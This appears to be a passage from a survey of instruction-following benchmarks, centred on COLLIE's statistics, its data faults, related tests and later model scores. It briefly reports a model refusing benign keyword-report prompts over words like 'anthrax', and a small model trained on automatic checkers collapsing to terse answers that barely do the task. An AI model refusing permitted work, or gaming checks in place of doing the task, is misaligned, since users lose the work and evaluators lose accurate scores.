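Rare structures are a bigger problem. Few paragraphs begin every sentence with the same word, as para01 requires, and those that do may come from a handful of documents, such as a hymn book. Suppose the program finds 20 such paragraphs, 12 in one book and eight in eight different documents. Then *m* is (144 + 8)/20 = 7.6, and with *r* = 0.2 the 20 items give about as much information as nine independent ones. The cap can't prevent this, because the hymn book stayed within its limit of 100 strings.

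A limit on the final values would work better. If each document could supply only one value per structure, *m* would be exactly 1, and 300 documents would still fill a group of 100 for the common structures. The program would have to search more documents for the rare ones. The drawback is that a long article would count no more than a short one.

### Clustered standard errors

A standard error is the typical size of the chance error in a score. The usual formula assumes that the items are independent, so it gives too small a figure when items from the same document tend to pass or fail together. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends a clustered standard error, which researchers in the social sciences already use:

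```
SE_clustered² = SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (s_i − s̄)(s_j − s̄)
```

*SE* is the usual standard error, *n* is the number of items, *s_i* is the score of item *i* (1 for a pass, 0 for a failure) and *s̄* is the average score. The sum covers every ordered pair of different items from the same document. A pair with matching scores adds a positive amount, and a pair with different scores adds a negative amount. The analyst doesn't need to guess *r*, because the formula accounts for the correlation using the scores.

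Suppose 100 items come from 50 documents, two from each, and a model passes half of the items. The usual standard error is 5 percentage points. If the model always gets the same result on both items from a document, the clustered standard error is 7.1 points, as it would be for 50 independent items.

Miller calculated both kinds of error for real models on three tests:

| Test | What forms a cluster | Clustered error ÷ usual error |
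|---|---|---|
| DROP | questions about one passage | 3.05 |
| MGSM | one maths problem in several languages | 1.88 |
| RACE-H | questions about one passage | 1.10 |

MGSM has 250 problems in ten versions each, so its ratio of 1.88 implies a design effect of 1.88² = 3.5 and an *r* of about 0.28. An *r* of 0.2 is therefore reasonable for an illustration, though COLLIE's items have less in common than translations of one problem.

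The public copy of COLLIE-v1 records the source document of every corpus-based item, so anyone with a model's results can calculate clustered errors. *evalci* (2026) describes a small Python library that does this from a table of per-item results. Since none of the 89 corpus-based items in the sample share a document, the correction would probably be small for the dataset as a whole, but it could be larger within a rare structure.

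Items can share a template as well as a document. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) points out that when many prompts come from a few templates, the number of prompts overstates how much evidence there is. All of COLLIE's items come from 13 structures, which is fine for a claim about those structures but leaves only 13 clusters to support a claim about constraints in general. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, cites about 50 clusters as the usual minimum, because clustered standard errors tend to come out too small with fewer.

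Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, warn that even without clustering, the usual error bars are far too narrow for tests with fewer than a few hundred items. No COLLIE group has more than 100 items. GPT-4 passed every prompt that required each sentence to begin with a given word, so the usual formula gives a standard error of zero. But if that group had 20 independent items, a model that fails 10 percent of such prompts would still get a perfect score 12 percent of the time.

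Comparing two models is easier than measuring one if both answer the same prompts. An unusually hard set of prompts lowers both scores, so taking the difference on each prompt cancels much of the error. If the two models' scores have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5 across prompts, using the same prompts halves the variance of the difference compared with using a separate sample for each model.

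### Why 20 trials per prompt add no items

Yao and colleagues gave each of their 1,435 prompts to GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 20 times, because a model's answer varies from one attempt to the next. This produced 28,700 texts for each model. The paper's main text and appendix disagree on the number of trials for the other models, which was either 20 or 30 for PaLM-2 and either 5 or 10 for the two small ones.

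But the trials only reduce the noise in the model's answers. They don't reduce the error that comes from having picked these prompts and not others. Miller separates the two:

```
variance of the score = (V + W/K) / n
```

*V* is the variance in difficulty between prompts, *W* is the average variance between answers to the same prompt, *K* is the number of trials and *n* is the number of prompts. Raising *K* shrinks only the second term. In Miller's example, the prompts' chances of success are spread evenly from 0 to 1, which makes *V* 1/12 and *W* 1/6. For a group of 100 such prompts, the standard errors are:

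| Trials per prompt | Standard error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 points |
| 4 | 3.5 points |
| 20 | 3.0 points |
| unlimited | 2.9 points |

Treating the 2,000 answers as independent would give a standard error of 1.1 points, little more than a third of the correct value. The right method is to average the trials for each prompt, then calculate the standard error across prompts. The COLLIE paper shows standard errors in its figures but doesn't specify which method it used.

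The design effect gives the same result when each prompt's trials form a cluster. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people language models mention by name, collected 20 answers to each prompt. Answers to the same prompt had a correlation of 0.258, so the study's 2,400 answers gave as much information as 407 independent ones.

For COLLIE the correlation may be even higher. GPT-4 passed 50.9 percent of the time, but it produced at least one correct answer in 20 tries for only about 63 percent of prompts. If every prompt had a success chance near 50 percent, almost all of them would get a correct answer within 20 tries. So GPT-4 must fail some prompts nearly every time and pass others easily. If about 37 percent of prompts have no chance of success, *r* is at least 0.6, and 20 trials of one prompt give less information than two independent answers. Part of this correlation comes from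 some structures being harder than others, so the correlation within a single structure is probably lower.

Repeated trials also make it easy to confuse the share of prompts with the share of responses. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* gives an example from Anthropic's documentation for Claude 2. Of 328 prompts, four led to a response rated more harmful than a standard refusal. But the model had answered each prompt five times, and the documentation doesn't give the number of harmful responses among the 1,640. Reports of constraint tests should state whether the success rate is a share of responses or of prompts.

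### Repeated prompts and bunched values

Of the 2,080 items, 645 (31 percent) repeat a prompt that another item already has. Structures made only of numbers often cause these repeats. For example, a news report about a starving polar bear and Elizabeth Bisland's rhyming stanza both produced a request for three sentences of 10 to 17 words. Repeats are rare when the structure quotes text, because two news stories are unlikely to share a length and three words in the same positions.

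The sample of 100 has 91 different prompts. The nine repeats come from para03 (four), para02 (three), sent03 (one) and word01 (one). The share of repeats is lower than in the full dataset because a small sample has fewer chances for prompts to match.

Testing a model on two items with the same prompt is like running the same task twice, so the number of different prompts is a better guide to the size of the test than the number of items. But deleting the repeats can change the success rate, because rare requests then count as much as common ones. Suppose a group has 60 items that ask for three sentences, of which a model passes 90 percent, 30 that ask for four, of which it passes 60 percent, and 10 that ask for five, of which it passes 30 percent. Its success rate is 75 percent. If the designer keeps one item for each number of sentences, the expected rate falls to 60 percent.

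Repeated values are common because many measurements cluster around a typical value. Of the 33 items for para02 and para03 in the sample, 25 require three sentences, three require four and five require five. The score for these structures therefore mostly reflects performance on three-sentence paragraphs.

Yao and colleagues say that some structures yielded few valid targets because of bunching. Bunching explains a shortage of different prompts better than a shortage of items, since the released data contains repeats within a group. For example, two Wikipedia biographies each produced a request for three sentences of 14 to 16 words.

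A designer who wants to cover longer paragraphs can draw equal numbers of items for each sentence count, so that no single count makes up most of the test, and report the success rate for each count separately. Weighting those rates by how common each count is in the corpus gives the average for typical text.

### Inspection by hand

Yao and colleagues checked five of the up to 100 values in each group and revised the filters when they saw a systematic fault. Such a check can expose a fault that affects most of a group, but five clean examples are weak evidence that the rest are clean.

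If a share *p* of the values is faulty, the chance that five random ones are all sound is (1 − *p*)⁵. With *p* = 0.45, this is 5 percent. So after finding no fault in five values, a reader can be 95 percent confident only that the fault rate is below about 45 percent. Ruling out lower rates takes much more reading:

| Values read without finding a fault | Highest fault rate still compatible, at 95% confidence |
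|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

Sampling five values from each of 33 groups gives 165 values. Finding no faults in them would put the overall fault rate below about 2 percent. This limit would not apply to each group separately, and faults tend to concentrate in particular groups.

Repeating the check until a batch looks clean weakens it further. If 20 percent of items are faulty, a batch of five has a 33 percent chance of being clean. Someone who changed the filters after every bad batch without lowering the fault rate would still have a 70 percent chance of seeing a clean batch within three rounds. It is safer to settle the filters first and then read a larger, fresh sample. Reading all 2,080 items is also feasible, since it would take about 35 hours at a minute each.

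For para02, para03 and pass01, Yao and colleagues also filtered the examples by hand to make sure that they were clean and had "proper lengths". These structures supply 48 of the 100 sampled items, and at least seven of the 48 still have a clear fault: two wrong sentence counts, the moth citation, the weather bulletin, the poets' names, the plywood company's unfinished sentence and the required ending that begins "Val went". Some of these are easy to miss, but the weather bulletin is not, so the filtering was probably quick or aimed mainly at length.

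Selecting by length also affects the distribution of values. The sampled passages may have only three or four paragraphs because of this selection, a range set in the program, or both. In any case, the lengths in these three structures partly reflect what the designers considered suitable, and designers who choose lengths this way should publish their limits.

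## Constraints from captions, news articles, company filings and chat logs

COLLIE takes the values in each constraint from a text that satisfies it. Other designers use their corpora as a source of words that tend to occur together, articles to rewrite, specialised vocabulary, or whole requests that people have typed to a chatbot. Most of these designs lack COLLIE's proof that a natural solution exists, but they offer more realistic requests, newer text or closer control over difficulty.

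### Words that occur together in captions

*CommonGen* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2019) gives a model a few everyday words, and the model must write a sentence that uses them all. For "dog", "frisbee", "catch" and "throw", one good answer is "a man throws a frisbee and his dog catches it". COLLIE's sent04 has almost the same form, but CommonGen is meant to test common sense. Lin, Zhou and colleagues point out that a random set such as "apple", "fold" and "rope" may not suggest any sensible scene, so they looked for words that occur together in picture and video captions, which mostly describe ordinary situations.

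Their program labelled the part of speech of every word in several caption collections and matched the words to ConceptNet, a database of everyday concepts. It then counted how many captions contained each combination of three, four or five concepts. Sampling in proportion to these counts gave an unnaturally skewed collection, so they weighted each set *x* by a score:

```
score(x) = |S(x)| × (distinct words in S(x) / total words in S(x)) × ρ(x)
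```

*S(x)* is the set of distinct captions that contain every word in *x*. The last factor, *ρ(x)*, is the total number of word sets divided by the number that contain the most common word in *x*. It lowers the score of word sets that contain very common words, such as "man".

The first two factors multiply out to the number of distinct words divided by the average caption length. A hundred captions that describe one scene in much the same words therefore add little. Here is the calculation for two sets, with invented figures:

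| | "man", "sit", "bench" | "baker", "knead", "dough" |
|---|---|---|
| Captions | 100 | 20 |
| Average length | 10 words | 10 words |
| Distinct words | 200 | 100 |
| *ρ* | 2 | 20 |
| Score | 40 | 200 |

The baker example scores five times as high despite having a fifth as many captions. In COLLIE, values that are common in the corpus dominate, whereas Lin and colleagues judged their corpus a poor guide to how common a scene is in life.

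The captions prove that each set of words has a solution, but the test doesn't use them as reference texts, since models might have seen them in training. Crowd workers wrote new sentences instead, about five for each of the 1,497 test sets. Lin and colleagues replaced sets for which most of these sentences made no sense, so people had tried every task before a model did. The test sets contain four or five words, and no two words from a test set occur together in any training set.

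One of the scores, coverage, is the average share of required words that appear in the output. It accepts inflected forms, so "throws" counts as "throw". Another, SPICE, compares the scene in the output with the scenes in the human sentences. The two can disagree sharply:

| Writer | Coverage | SPICE | How often readers ranked it first |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConstLeven, a system built to include required words | 94.5% | 20.1 | 3.2% |
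| T5, a general language model | 95.3% | 28.9 | 26.8% |
| People | 99.3% | 52.4 | not ranked |

A checker that only looked for the words would rate the two systems almost equally, although readers clearly preferred T5. Both systems are old, and GPT-4 later did tasks of this kind easily, but any test that checks for words but not meaning has the same problem.

### News articles as material to rewrite

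*LiveBench* (White, Dooley and colleagues, 2024) is a broad benchmark whose designers regularly replace its questions. Its instruction-following part gives the model a recent Guardian article to paraphrase, simplify, summarise or use as the basis for a story. The model must also obey several randomly drawn instructions, such as a minimum length or an exact closing phrase. These instructions belong to 16 of IFEval's 25 types, because White and colleagues left out those they thought had no real-world use.

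The corpus supplies the text to work on, and the constraints come from elsewhere. This makes the requests more realistic, since people ask for summaries of a certain length and rarely ask for a 14-word sentence whose eighth word is "leanings". But the article is not an answer to the prompt, so nothing in the corpus shows that the instructions can all be followed at once.

White and colleagues also ignore the article when scoring and check only whether the answer follows the added instructions. If the prompt asked for a summary of at least 300 words, 300 words on an unrelated topic would pass.

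Taking some of the values from the article would make this harder. *IFHierBench* (2026) does so in a task that asks for a news brief of at most 80 words. Its program collects words related to the task, such as "report", "policy" and "briefing", and requires the answer to include some of them. It also groups incompatible constraints, such as all capitals and all lower case, and applies at most one from each group to any part of the answer.

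LiveBench's main advantage is that it uses new text. White and colleagues planned to replace about a sixth of the questions every month, which would renew the whole benchmark in about six months. They also hold back new questions for a month, so a sixth of the test is always private. *Position* (2026), a paper about the evidence behind claims of record performance, gives the same schedule and counts 21 datasets in seven categories.

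But the schedule applies to the benchmark as a whole, and updates go first to the oldest and easiest tasks. The first two updates changed only reasoning, coding and mathematics questions, not the news tasks. Anyone who relies on the articles being new should check their dates.

New articles also don't change the instruction types, so a model trained on thousands of IFEval-style instructions has still practised exactly what the checker scores. The score doesn't depend on the article's content, so having read the article before would help a model little. Fresh text matters more for a test like COLLIE, where the corpus contains a correct answer.

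### Hundreds of keywords from company filings

COLLIE combines constraints but doesn't vary their number step by step. In *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025) built a test that does, IFScale. They compiled a list of 500 business words from US company filings. The prompt asks for a professional report and lists the words it must contain, such as "customer" and "revenue". The designer can require any number of these words, up to all 500, without changing the rest of the prompt.

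The score is the share of required words that appear, so a model gets partial credit. COLLIE's all-or-nothing rule would be nearly useless here, because a model with an independent 99 percent chance of including each word would include all 500 only 0.7 percent of the time.

A single keyword request is easy to follow. *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) found that GPT-4o followed such a request 98 percent of the time when it was the only instruction. IFScale is difficult because it asks for many words at once. In July 2025, the best of 20 models included 68 percent of the words when the prompt listed all 500, and models tended to favour the instructions near the top of the list.

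Newer models no longer have that difficulty. *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* describes a May 2026 rerun by Arize, which sells monitoring tools for AI systems. The rerun used the same strict checker, which rejects "customers" if the prompt requires "customer". Three of the original models scored about the same as before, but newer ones included all 500 words.

Arize raised the number of keywords and eventually needed a vocabulary of 10,000 words. Apart from one dip, GPT-5.5 included 99 percent of the required words in prompts with up to 5,000 of them. DeepSeek V4 Pro began to miss words at about 750 and missed nearly half at 2,000.

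An adjustable test can keep up with better models in this way, but the longer lists brought in other sources of failure:

- Claude Opus 4.7 refused some prompts because of combinations such as "anthrax" and "cyanide". Arize had to remove suspicious words from the list and still retried many prompts.
- GPT-5.5 sometimes stopped and explained that it could not fit 4,000 terms into a coherent report.
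- Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes spent its whole output allowance on reasoning and wrote little or no report.

Part of the problem is that more keywords require a longer report. If one word in five is a required keyword, a report with 500 keywords has 2,500 words, and one with 5,000 has 25,000, the length of a short book. At that length, the score depends on how much a model can and will write, as well as on how many instructions it can track.

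Taking keywords from company filings guarantees that they suit a business report, but it doesn't supply a reference text for each prompt. Some response will always pass the checker, because a bare list of the keywords would. The prompt tells the model not to simply repeat the constraints, but a checker that only matches words can't enforce that.

### Requests copied from chat logs

*SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) took complete constraints from real users. It started with LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million conversations between people and chatbots from April to August 2023. It used a language model to read the English conversations and extract every condition that users had put on the form, style or structure of an answer. It left out conditions on content, which were harder to extract and less likely to suit other tasks.

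The pool then went through several filters. Software removed text in other languages and near-duplicates. A list of bad words removed unsafe requests, along with anything containing the letters "sex", "porn" or "nud". (The last of these would also remove a request for "a gentle nudge".) Three language models acted as judges for the remaining filters, which tried each constraint on 100 tasks:

| Filter | What a constraint needs to pass | Example of what it should remove |
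|---|---|---|
| Applicability | each judge finds that it suits at least 70% of the tasks | a demand for a Python function |
| Non-triviality | each judge finds that at least 70% of answers break it when the prompt doesn't mention it | "Answer in proper English." |
| Objectivity | all three judges agree on whether an answer follows it, for at least 70% of the tasks | "Write a creative response." |

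The paper calls the first of these a test of whether a constraint is "satisfiable", but the judges only decide whether the constraint fits the task, not whether any answer could meet it.

The objectivity filter can pass subjective constraints because judges can agree by chance. If three judges each answer "yes" at random 90 percent of the time, all three will agree in 0.9³ + 0.1³ = 73 percent of cases, so the constraint passes. This may help explain why the final pool still includes "Include humor and irony" and "Make the answer absurd and hilarious". Subtracting the agreement expected by chance would make the filter stricter.

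The filters left 1,446 constraints. Each comes from something a user typed, but the mix is no longer typical of what users ask for. Removing duplicates makes a request from a thousand people count about as much as a request from one, and the non-triviality filter removes conditions that models meet without being told. The published examples tend to be playful, with requests for rap battles, biblical prose and teasing replies.

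Some constraints also make little sense outside their original conversation, such as one that requires the response to start with "[POLYTORIA]". COLLIE has the same problem when it uses a weather bulletin as the template for three paragraphs.

The conversations in the test are invented. A language model wrote 50 questions that each of 200 fictional people might ask during a day. The test inserts the constraints into these conversations, with wording such as "In every reply, abide by this rule". It varies how many constraints apply and whether they arrive together, accumulate or replace one another.

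When the first message set a single constraint, the average share of answers following it dropped by 26 percentage points between the first turn and the fiftieth. The drop was 38 points when the first message set three constraints. A test of single sentences can't detect this kind of failure.

### Generating the documents and constraints

LIFT-Bench takes very little from a corpus. Each task asks for a document on some subject, usually with a set outline, and attaches conditions to individual sections. The subjects are titles from a list of important Wikipedia articles. A program generates a random outline structure, a language model fills in the headings, and separate generators propose conditions for each section. The pipeline then samples from these conditions.

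Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026), in *LIFT*, give four reasons for building a new test:

- Existing checkers ignore the main task, so a model can satisfy them without doing what the user asked.
- The constraints in the most-used tests are mostly about words and formatting.
- People write the constraints for many tests by hand, which limits their size and makes it hard to cover new subjects.
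- Existing tests measure difficulty by the total number of constraints and ignore how densely they are packed.

Only some of these complaints about tests such as IFEval apply to constraints from a corpus. COLLIE's pipeline can produce new items without anyone writing them. But like IFEval's, its checker tests only the stated condition, and most of its prompts don't specify a subject.

Goldstein and colleagues found that training a model to pass such checkers can make its answers much shorter. They rewarded a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, for satisfying constraints from IFTrain, a set that can be checked automatically. The reward reached its maximum, but the median answer shrank from 114 words to 28.5, and some answers contained little more than the required words. When they trained on their own tasks, which also reward relevant content, the median stayed above 380 words.

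Generating a test also gives close control over its difficulty. Versions with the same type of outline have the same subjects and headings and differ only in the number of conditions. On short documents, GPT-5 nano's average score fell from 0.71 with the fewest conditions to 0.47 with the most, while GPT-5.5's fell only from 0.97 to 0.93. In a corpus-derived test, a prompt with more conditions usually comes from a different text, so it differs in other ways too.

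Difficulty seems to depend on more than the number of conditions. GPT-5.5 averaged 0.96 on prompts where each condition applied to one section, but 0.71 on prompts where every condition applied to the whole answer, even though the second group had far fewer conditions.

The drawback is that no reference text shows the conditions to be compatible, and the pipeline doesn't check them against one another. In the paper's example, the model must write a section on the history of the Ice Hockey World Championships in German and use the word "tournament" at least three times. The German word is "Turnier", so the model has to work an English word into German prose. This is possible, but conditions taken from a German article would be unlikely to include it.

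Generated text also needs filtering. The pipeline drops an item if any step fails, which removed 34 percent of the test subjects for long documents. Goldstein and colleagues also tried having a model rewrite the prompts in more natural language, but the model sometimes followed the conditions in them and wrote the request entirely in capitals.

### When a model does the checking

A program can count keywords but can't determine whether a reply is snarky or whether a section covers its subject. SEQUOR and LIFT-Bench therefore use model judges, which err in opposite directions.

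To test SEQUOR's judge, Canaverde and colleagues had other models write answers intended to follow or break a constraint. The judge recognised 98.8 percent of the violations but accepted only 88.3 percent of the answers meant to comply. At that rate, a model that followed every constraint would score about 88 percent with one constraint and 69 percent with three (0.883³), if the judge's errors were independent. The true error rate may be lower, because some of the answers meant to comply may not have done so, and the researchers checked only a subset by hand.

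LIFT-Bench's judge is too lenient. In a sample of 305 human-labelled answers, it rejected only six of the 227 good ones but accepted 45 of the 78 bad ones. It accepted 68 of the bad ones when it was given the whole document instead of the relevant part.

The violations in the SEQUOR check were probably easier to spot than ordinary mistakes, since models had written them on purpose. *IF-RewardBench* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on models' ordinary answers, most of which people had labelled. The best judge, Gemini 3 Pro, had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.91 at identifying constraints that an answer had followed and 0.68 at identifying those it had broken. People scored 0.92 and 0.74. Constraints on style were also harder to judge than objective ones, which is a problem for a pool with many requests for humour.

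### Showing that a task is possible

Designers without a reference text can have a model attempt each task to check that it is possible. Canaverde and colleagues did this for sets of three constraints. They counted a task as solved if at least one of four models produced an answer that all the judges accepted, and they kept a set only if at least 70 percent of the tasks tried with it were solved. This left 948 sets, though a set could still be impossible for a particular question in the test.

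Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *COMPLEXIF*, applied a similar rule to every task. A strong model gets up to eight attempts, and the task stays only if one of them satisfies every constraint. This tests the actual prompt, including its subject. It also removes many tasks that are possible but hard:

| Model's chance of success per attempt | Chance that the task survives |
|---|---|
| 50% | 99.6% |
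| 10% | 57% |
| 1% | 8% |

After this filter, most remaining tasks had only one constraint and a few constraint types dominated, so Xu and colleagues rebalanced the set. On the rebalanced set, the best model met every constraint in only 48.4 percent of the tasks that a program could check.

An advantage of a reference text is that it can prove a task is possible even if no current model can do it. The table shows what each source guarantees, with COLLIE included for comparison.

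| Test and source | Known solution | Realistic requests | Fresh text | Control of difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLLIE: Wikipedia, news, books | yes for the checker, usually for a reader | plausible values, unusual requests | no, nothing after March 2022 | partial: ranges of values, but fixed combinations |
| CommonGen: captions | yes, captions and sentences by crowd workers | everyday scenes, artificial task | new reference sentences, existing captions | partial: number of words and unfamiliar combinations |
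| LiveBench: news articles | no | yes, common writing tasks | yes, if the articles are replaced | limited: instructions drawn at random |
| IFScale: company filings | only a trivial one, a list of the words | suitable words, unrealistic number | no, a fixed vocabulary | strong: number of keywords |
| SEQUOR: chat logs | tested for sets of three, on most tasks | real constraints, invented conversations | no, chats from 2023 | strong: number and timing of constraints |
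| LIFT-Bench: generated | no | ordinary subjects, sometimes odd conditions | new items on demand | strong: number of conditions per section |

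## What the scores can and cannot show

In July 2023, the best model that Yao and colleagues tested met about half of COLLIE's constraints. By August 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5 met 99 percent of them. That score is surprising because so many of the dataset's reference texts are flawed, and it changes which flaws matter.

### The 2023 results

Yao and colleagues gave the prompts to five models without any worked examples. GPT-4 met 50.9 percent of the constraints, and the weakest model, the small open model Alpaca-7B, met 16.3 percent. GPT-4's success depended heavily on the structure:

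| How GPT-4 did | Structures |
|---|---|
| little trouble | word01, sent04, para01 |
| roughly 40 to 70 percent | word03, para04, para05, pass01 |
| mostly failed | word02, sent01, sent02, para03 |

(The paper's discussion doesn't put sent03 or para02 in any of these groups.)

GPT-4 always succeeded when each sentence had to begin with a given word, but only 40 to 60 percent of the time when each had to end with one. All the models had difficulty when the prompt fixed a word or letter at an arbitrary position, such as the eighth word of a sentence. Exact counts were harder than ranges, and ranges were harder than a single upper or lower limit.

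Score comparisons between these structures are hard to interpret because the structures differ in several ways at once. For example, Yao and colleagues compare word01 with sent03 to show that an extra condition makes a task harder. But word01 asks for a single word and sent03 for a whole sentence, so the extra condition may not explain the difference in scores.

They also told GPT-4 what it had got wrong, such as how many times it had used a letter. Three rounds of this feedback raised its success rate to 66 percent, which the paper describes as similar to the result of five independent attempts. That comparison must be rough, since the paper elsewhere gives about 63 percent for 20 attempts. Feedback therefore seems to have helped little more than trying again.

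Worked examples didn't help either. On an earlier, internal version of the dataset, Yao and colleagues put a solved item with the same structure, including its reference text, before each prompt. With the example, GPT-4's score went from 40.7 to 39.4 percent and GPT-3.5's from 23.1 to 23.6 percent. The researchers concluded that the models understood the instructions but had trouble writing text that satisfied them.

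An experiment in *Self-Steering Language Models* (Grand, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2025) supports this. GPT-4o wrote a program for each kind of task, and a much smaller model, Llama-3.2-1B, wrote the text under the program's control. The program could force a required word into its place or block words that would break a length limit. It kept several drafts going at once and dropped those in which a forced word was very unlikely to follow the text so far.

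On their own, GPT-4o passed 24 percent of COLLIE's sentence tasks and the small model passed 4 percent. With GPT-4o's programs, the small model passed 81 or 87 percent, depending on the search method. GPT-4o had example programs for other COLLIE structures, but not for the one it was working on. It could evidently write code for the constraints, but it couldn't keep track of them while writing a sentence.

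### From 51 to 99 percent

Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, largely overcame this difficulty. The scores below come from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API* (April 2025) and *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025).

| Model | Reasons before answering | COLLIE |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | no | 42.5% |
| GPT-4o (November 2024) | no | 50.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | no | 65.8% |
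| GPT-4.5 | no | 72.3% |
| o1 | yes | 95.3% |
| o4-mini | yes | 96.1% |
| GPT-5 nano | yes | 96.9% |
| o3 | yes | 98.4% |
| o3-mini | yes | 98.7% |
| GPT-5 | yes | 99.0% |

A reasoning model can draft a sentence, count its words and make "leanings" the eighth word before it answers, while a model that answers directly has to get each word right the first time. This explains why GPT-5 nano, the smallest GPT-5 model, does far better than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI describes as large and compute-intensive.

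COLLIE-v1 can therefore no longer rank the best reasoning models. In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of problems in evaluating language models, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) call a benchmark saturated when it has lost much of its power to separate the models of interest. Saturation can occur at scores below 100 percent, and it depends on which models are being compared. They cite a study of 60 widely used benchmarks in which 29 had high or very high saturation.

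COLLIE scores still differ among other models. The *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025), on a model from the Chinese company Meituan, compares seven chat models. Their COLLIE scores range from 43.8 percent for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 57.1 percent for LongCat-Flash, a spread of 13 points, while their IFEval scores are within 6 points of one another. Two months later, the *LongCat-Flash-Omni Technical Report* (2025) again used COLLIE alongside IFEval.

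The test was still in use in 2026. The Decoder's *Mistral's new Small 4 model punches above its weight* shows a benchmark chart that includes COLLIE for a new 119-billion-parameter model. On the LLM Stats leaderboard, a Mistral model of that size ranks between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, so its score is between 55 and 66 percent.

### Two scores for GPT-4.1

OpenAI gives GPT-4.1 a COLLIE score of 65.8 percent, while the *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* gives it 50.0 percent. This 16-point difference is larger than the spread among all seven models in the LongCat comparison. On IFEval, the two sources differ by only 2 points for the same model, so COLLIE scores are more sensitive to how the test is run.

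One possible cause is how the scores are averaged. Yao and colleagues weighted their average across groups of constraints, but someone else might give all 13 structures equal weight. In the sample of 100 items, para03 has 19 items and para01 has one. A model that passed the para01 item and failed every para03 item would average 50 percent across the two structures if each structure counted equally, but 5 percent if each item did.

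Scores may also differ because evaluators handle extra text differently. Some passage prompts tell the model to write only the passage, without labels such as "Paragraph 1". If the model adds a label or an introductory sentence, its response can fail a test that requires an exact count. An evaluator who removes these additions before running the checker will report a higher score than one who doesn't.

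The versions of the dataset also differ in size, and the two groups may have used different ones. Until someone reports all these choices, only COLLIE scores from the same run are safe to compare.

### Similar scores on all three corpora

Yao and colleagues found that each of the five models scored much the same on a given structure whether the values came from Wikipedia, news or books. This is the best evidence that the choice of corpus matters little. It suggests that another designer could leave out one of the three corpora without changing the scores much, and it makes it less likely that a model did well because it knew one corpus especially well.

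They go further and say that a model's ability to follow the logic of a constraint takes precedence over the particular values. But similar averages can hide large differences between values. Suppose a model passes 90 percent of requests for three sentences and 30 percent of requests for five. If Wikipedia and news supply the two lengths in the same proportions, the model gets the same score on both corpora, even though its pass rate depends heavily on the value.

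Some of the agreement was also unavoidable. If a model fails nearly every item of some kind, as the weaker models did on several structures, it will fail them whichever corpus they come from. Likewise, a model that scores 99 percent overall has almost no room to do better on one corpus than on another.

This comparison can't reveal faults common to all three corpora. All the items share a sentence splitter, a word tokenizer, a set of prompt templates and a checker. Suppose a model follows 60 percent of the constraints in each corpus, but the checker wrongly rejects a tenth of its correct answers. The model then scores 54 percent on all three, so the scores agree even though each is six points too low.

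The comparison can, however, give some evidence about faults that are more common in one corpus. For example, counting punctuation as words often makes a Project Gutenberg reference text fail its own prompt, but this doesn't happen to any of the sampled Wikipedia texts. If these inflated counts made the task much harder, models should have done worse on the Gutenberg texts. They apparently didn't, but the 2023 models failed most sent02 and para03 items anyway, which left little room for a difference, so the later scores are better evidence.

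### What 99 percent says about the faulty items

At least 14 of the 100 sampled items have a reference text that a person would reject as an answer to the prompt. If the same share holds for the items that OpenAI used, GPT-5 must have passed nearly all of them. Let *e* be the share of faulty items and *S* the overall score. Even if every failure fell on a faulty item, the share of faulty items that the model passed would be at least

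```
1 − (1 − S) / e
```

With *S* = 0.99 and *e* = 0.14, this is 93 percent. If the true share is 8 percent, lower than in the sample, the figure is still 88 percent. So the miscounted references rarely produce an impossible task.

The checker can fail a correct answer because of an apostrophe or a quotation mark, but a high score also limits how often this can have happened. If GPT-5 failed only 1 percent of the time, this happened to at most 1 percent of its answers. Either the model rarely used such punctuation or the punctuation rarely affected the result.

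The score puts no such limit on wrong passes. The checker compares numbers and strings, so for the prompt that requires "He", "buried" and "in", it would accept the meaningless "He buried in." A model could score 99 percent with many such answers or none, and people would have to read answers that passed to find out. If they read 100 random ones and all of them followed the prompt in the ordinary sense, the rate of wrong passes would probably be below 3 percent.

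The closest existing evidence is about coherence. Grand and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini rate how well each system's sentences read, on a scale of 1 to 10:

| System | Sentence tasks passed | Average coherence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 24% | 9.08 |
| o1 | 95% | 7.66 |
| Llama-3.2-1B with GPT-4o's programs | 81% | 5.71 |

The small model satisfied far more constraints than GPT-4o, but its sentences read much worse. A reader who saw only the success rate would think the small model writes better.

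The gap between GPT-4o and o1 is harder to interpret because the ratings include failed answers, and GPT-4o failed most of the time. A smooth sentence is easier to write without meeting the constraint, such as making "leanings" the eighth word. A fairer comparison would use only the answers that passed and have the same judge rate the reference texts, to show how natural a successful answer can be. On paragraph tasks, where GPT-4o passed 87 percent of the time and o1 99 percent, the difference in coherence was much smaller (9.27 against 8.82).

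Yao and colleagues used GPT-4 to rate the coherence of passages for pass01, and GPT-4's own passages scored about as high as the reference texts. These ratings may be biased toward GPT-4's own style.

### The last 1 percent

Errors in a test's answer key limit the score a model can earn by answering correctly. If 3 percent of the key's answers are wrong, a model that always gives the right answer scores 97 percent. However, a score of 97 percent does not show that a model answered every question correctly.

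COLLIE has no answer key of this kind. It doesn't use its reference texts in scoring, and many different answers can pass. A wrong target value therefore lowers the highest achievable score only if it makes the task impossible or causes the checker to reject good answers.

The passage items whose required endings contain stray punctuation (four of the 100 in the sample) are likely candidates. But if 4 percent of all items have this problem, GPT-5 failed at most a quarter of them. Word02 items built on rare words like "teleferiques" are also easy to fail, but they are valid, so failing one doesn't indicate an error in the data.

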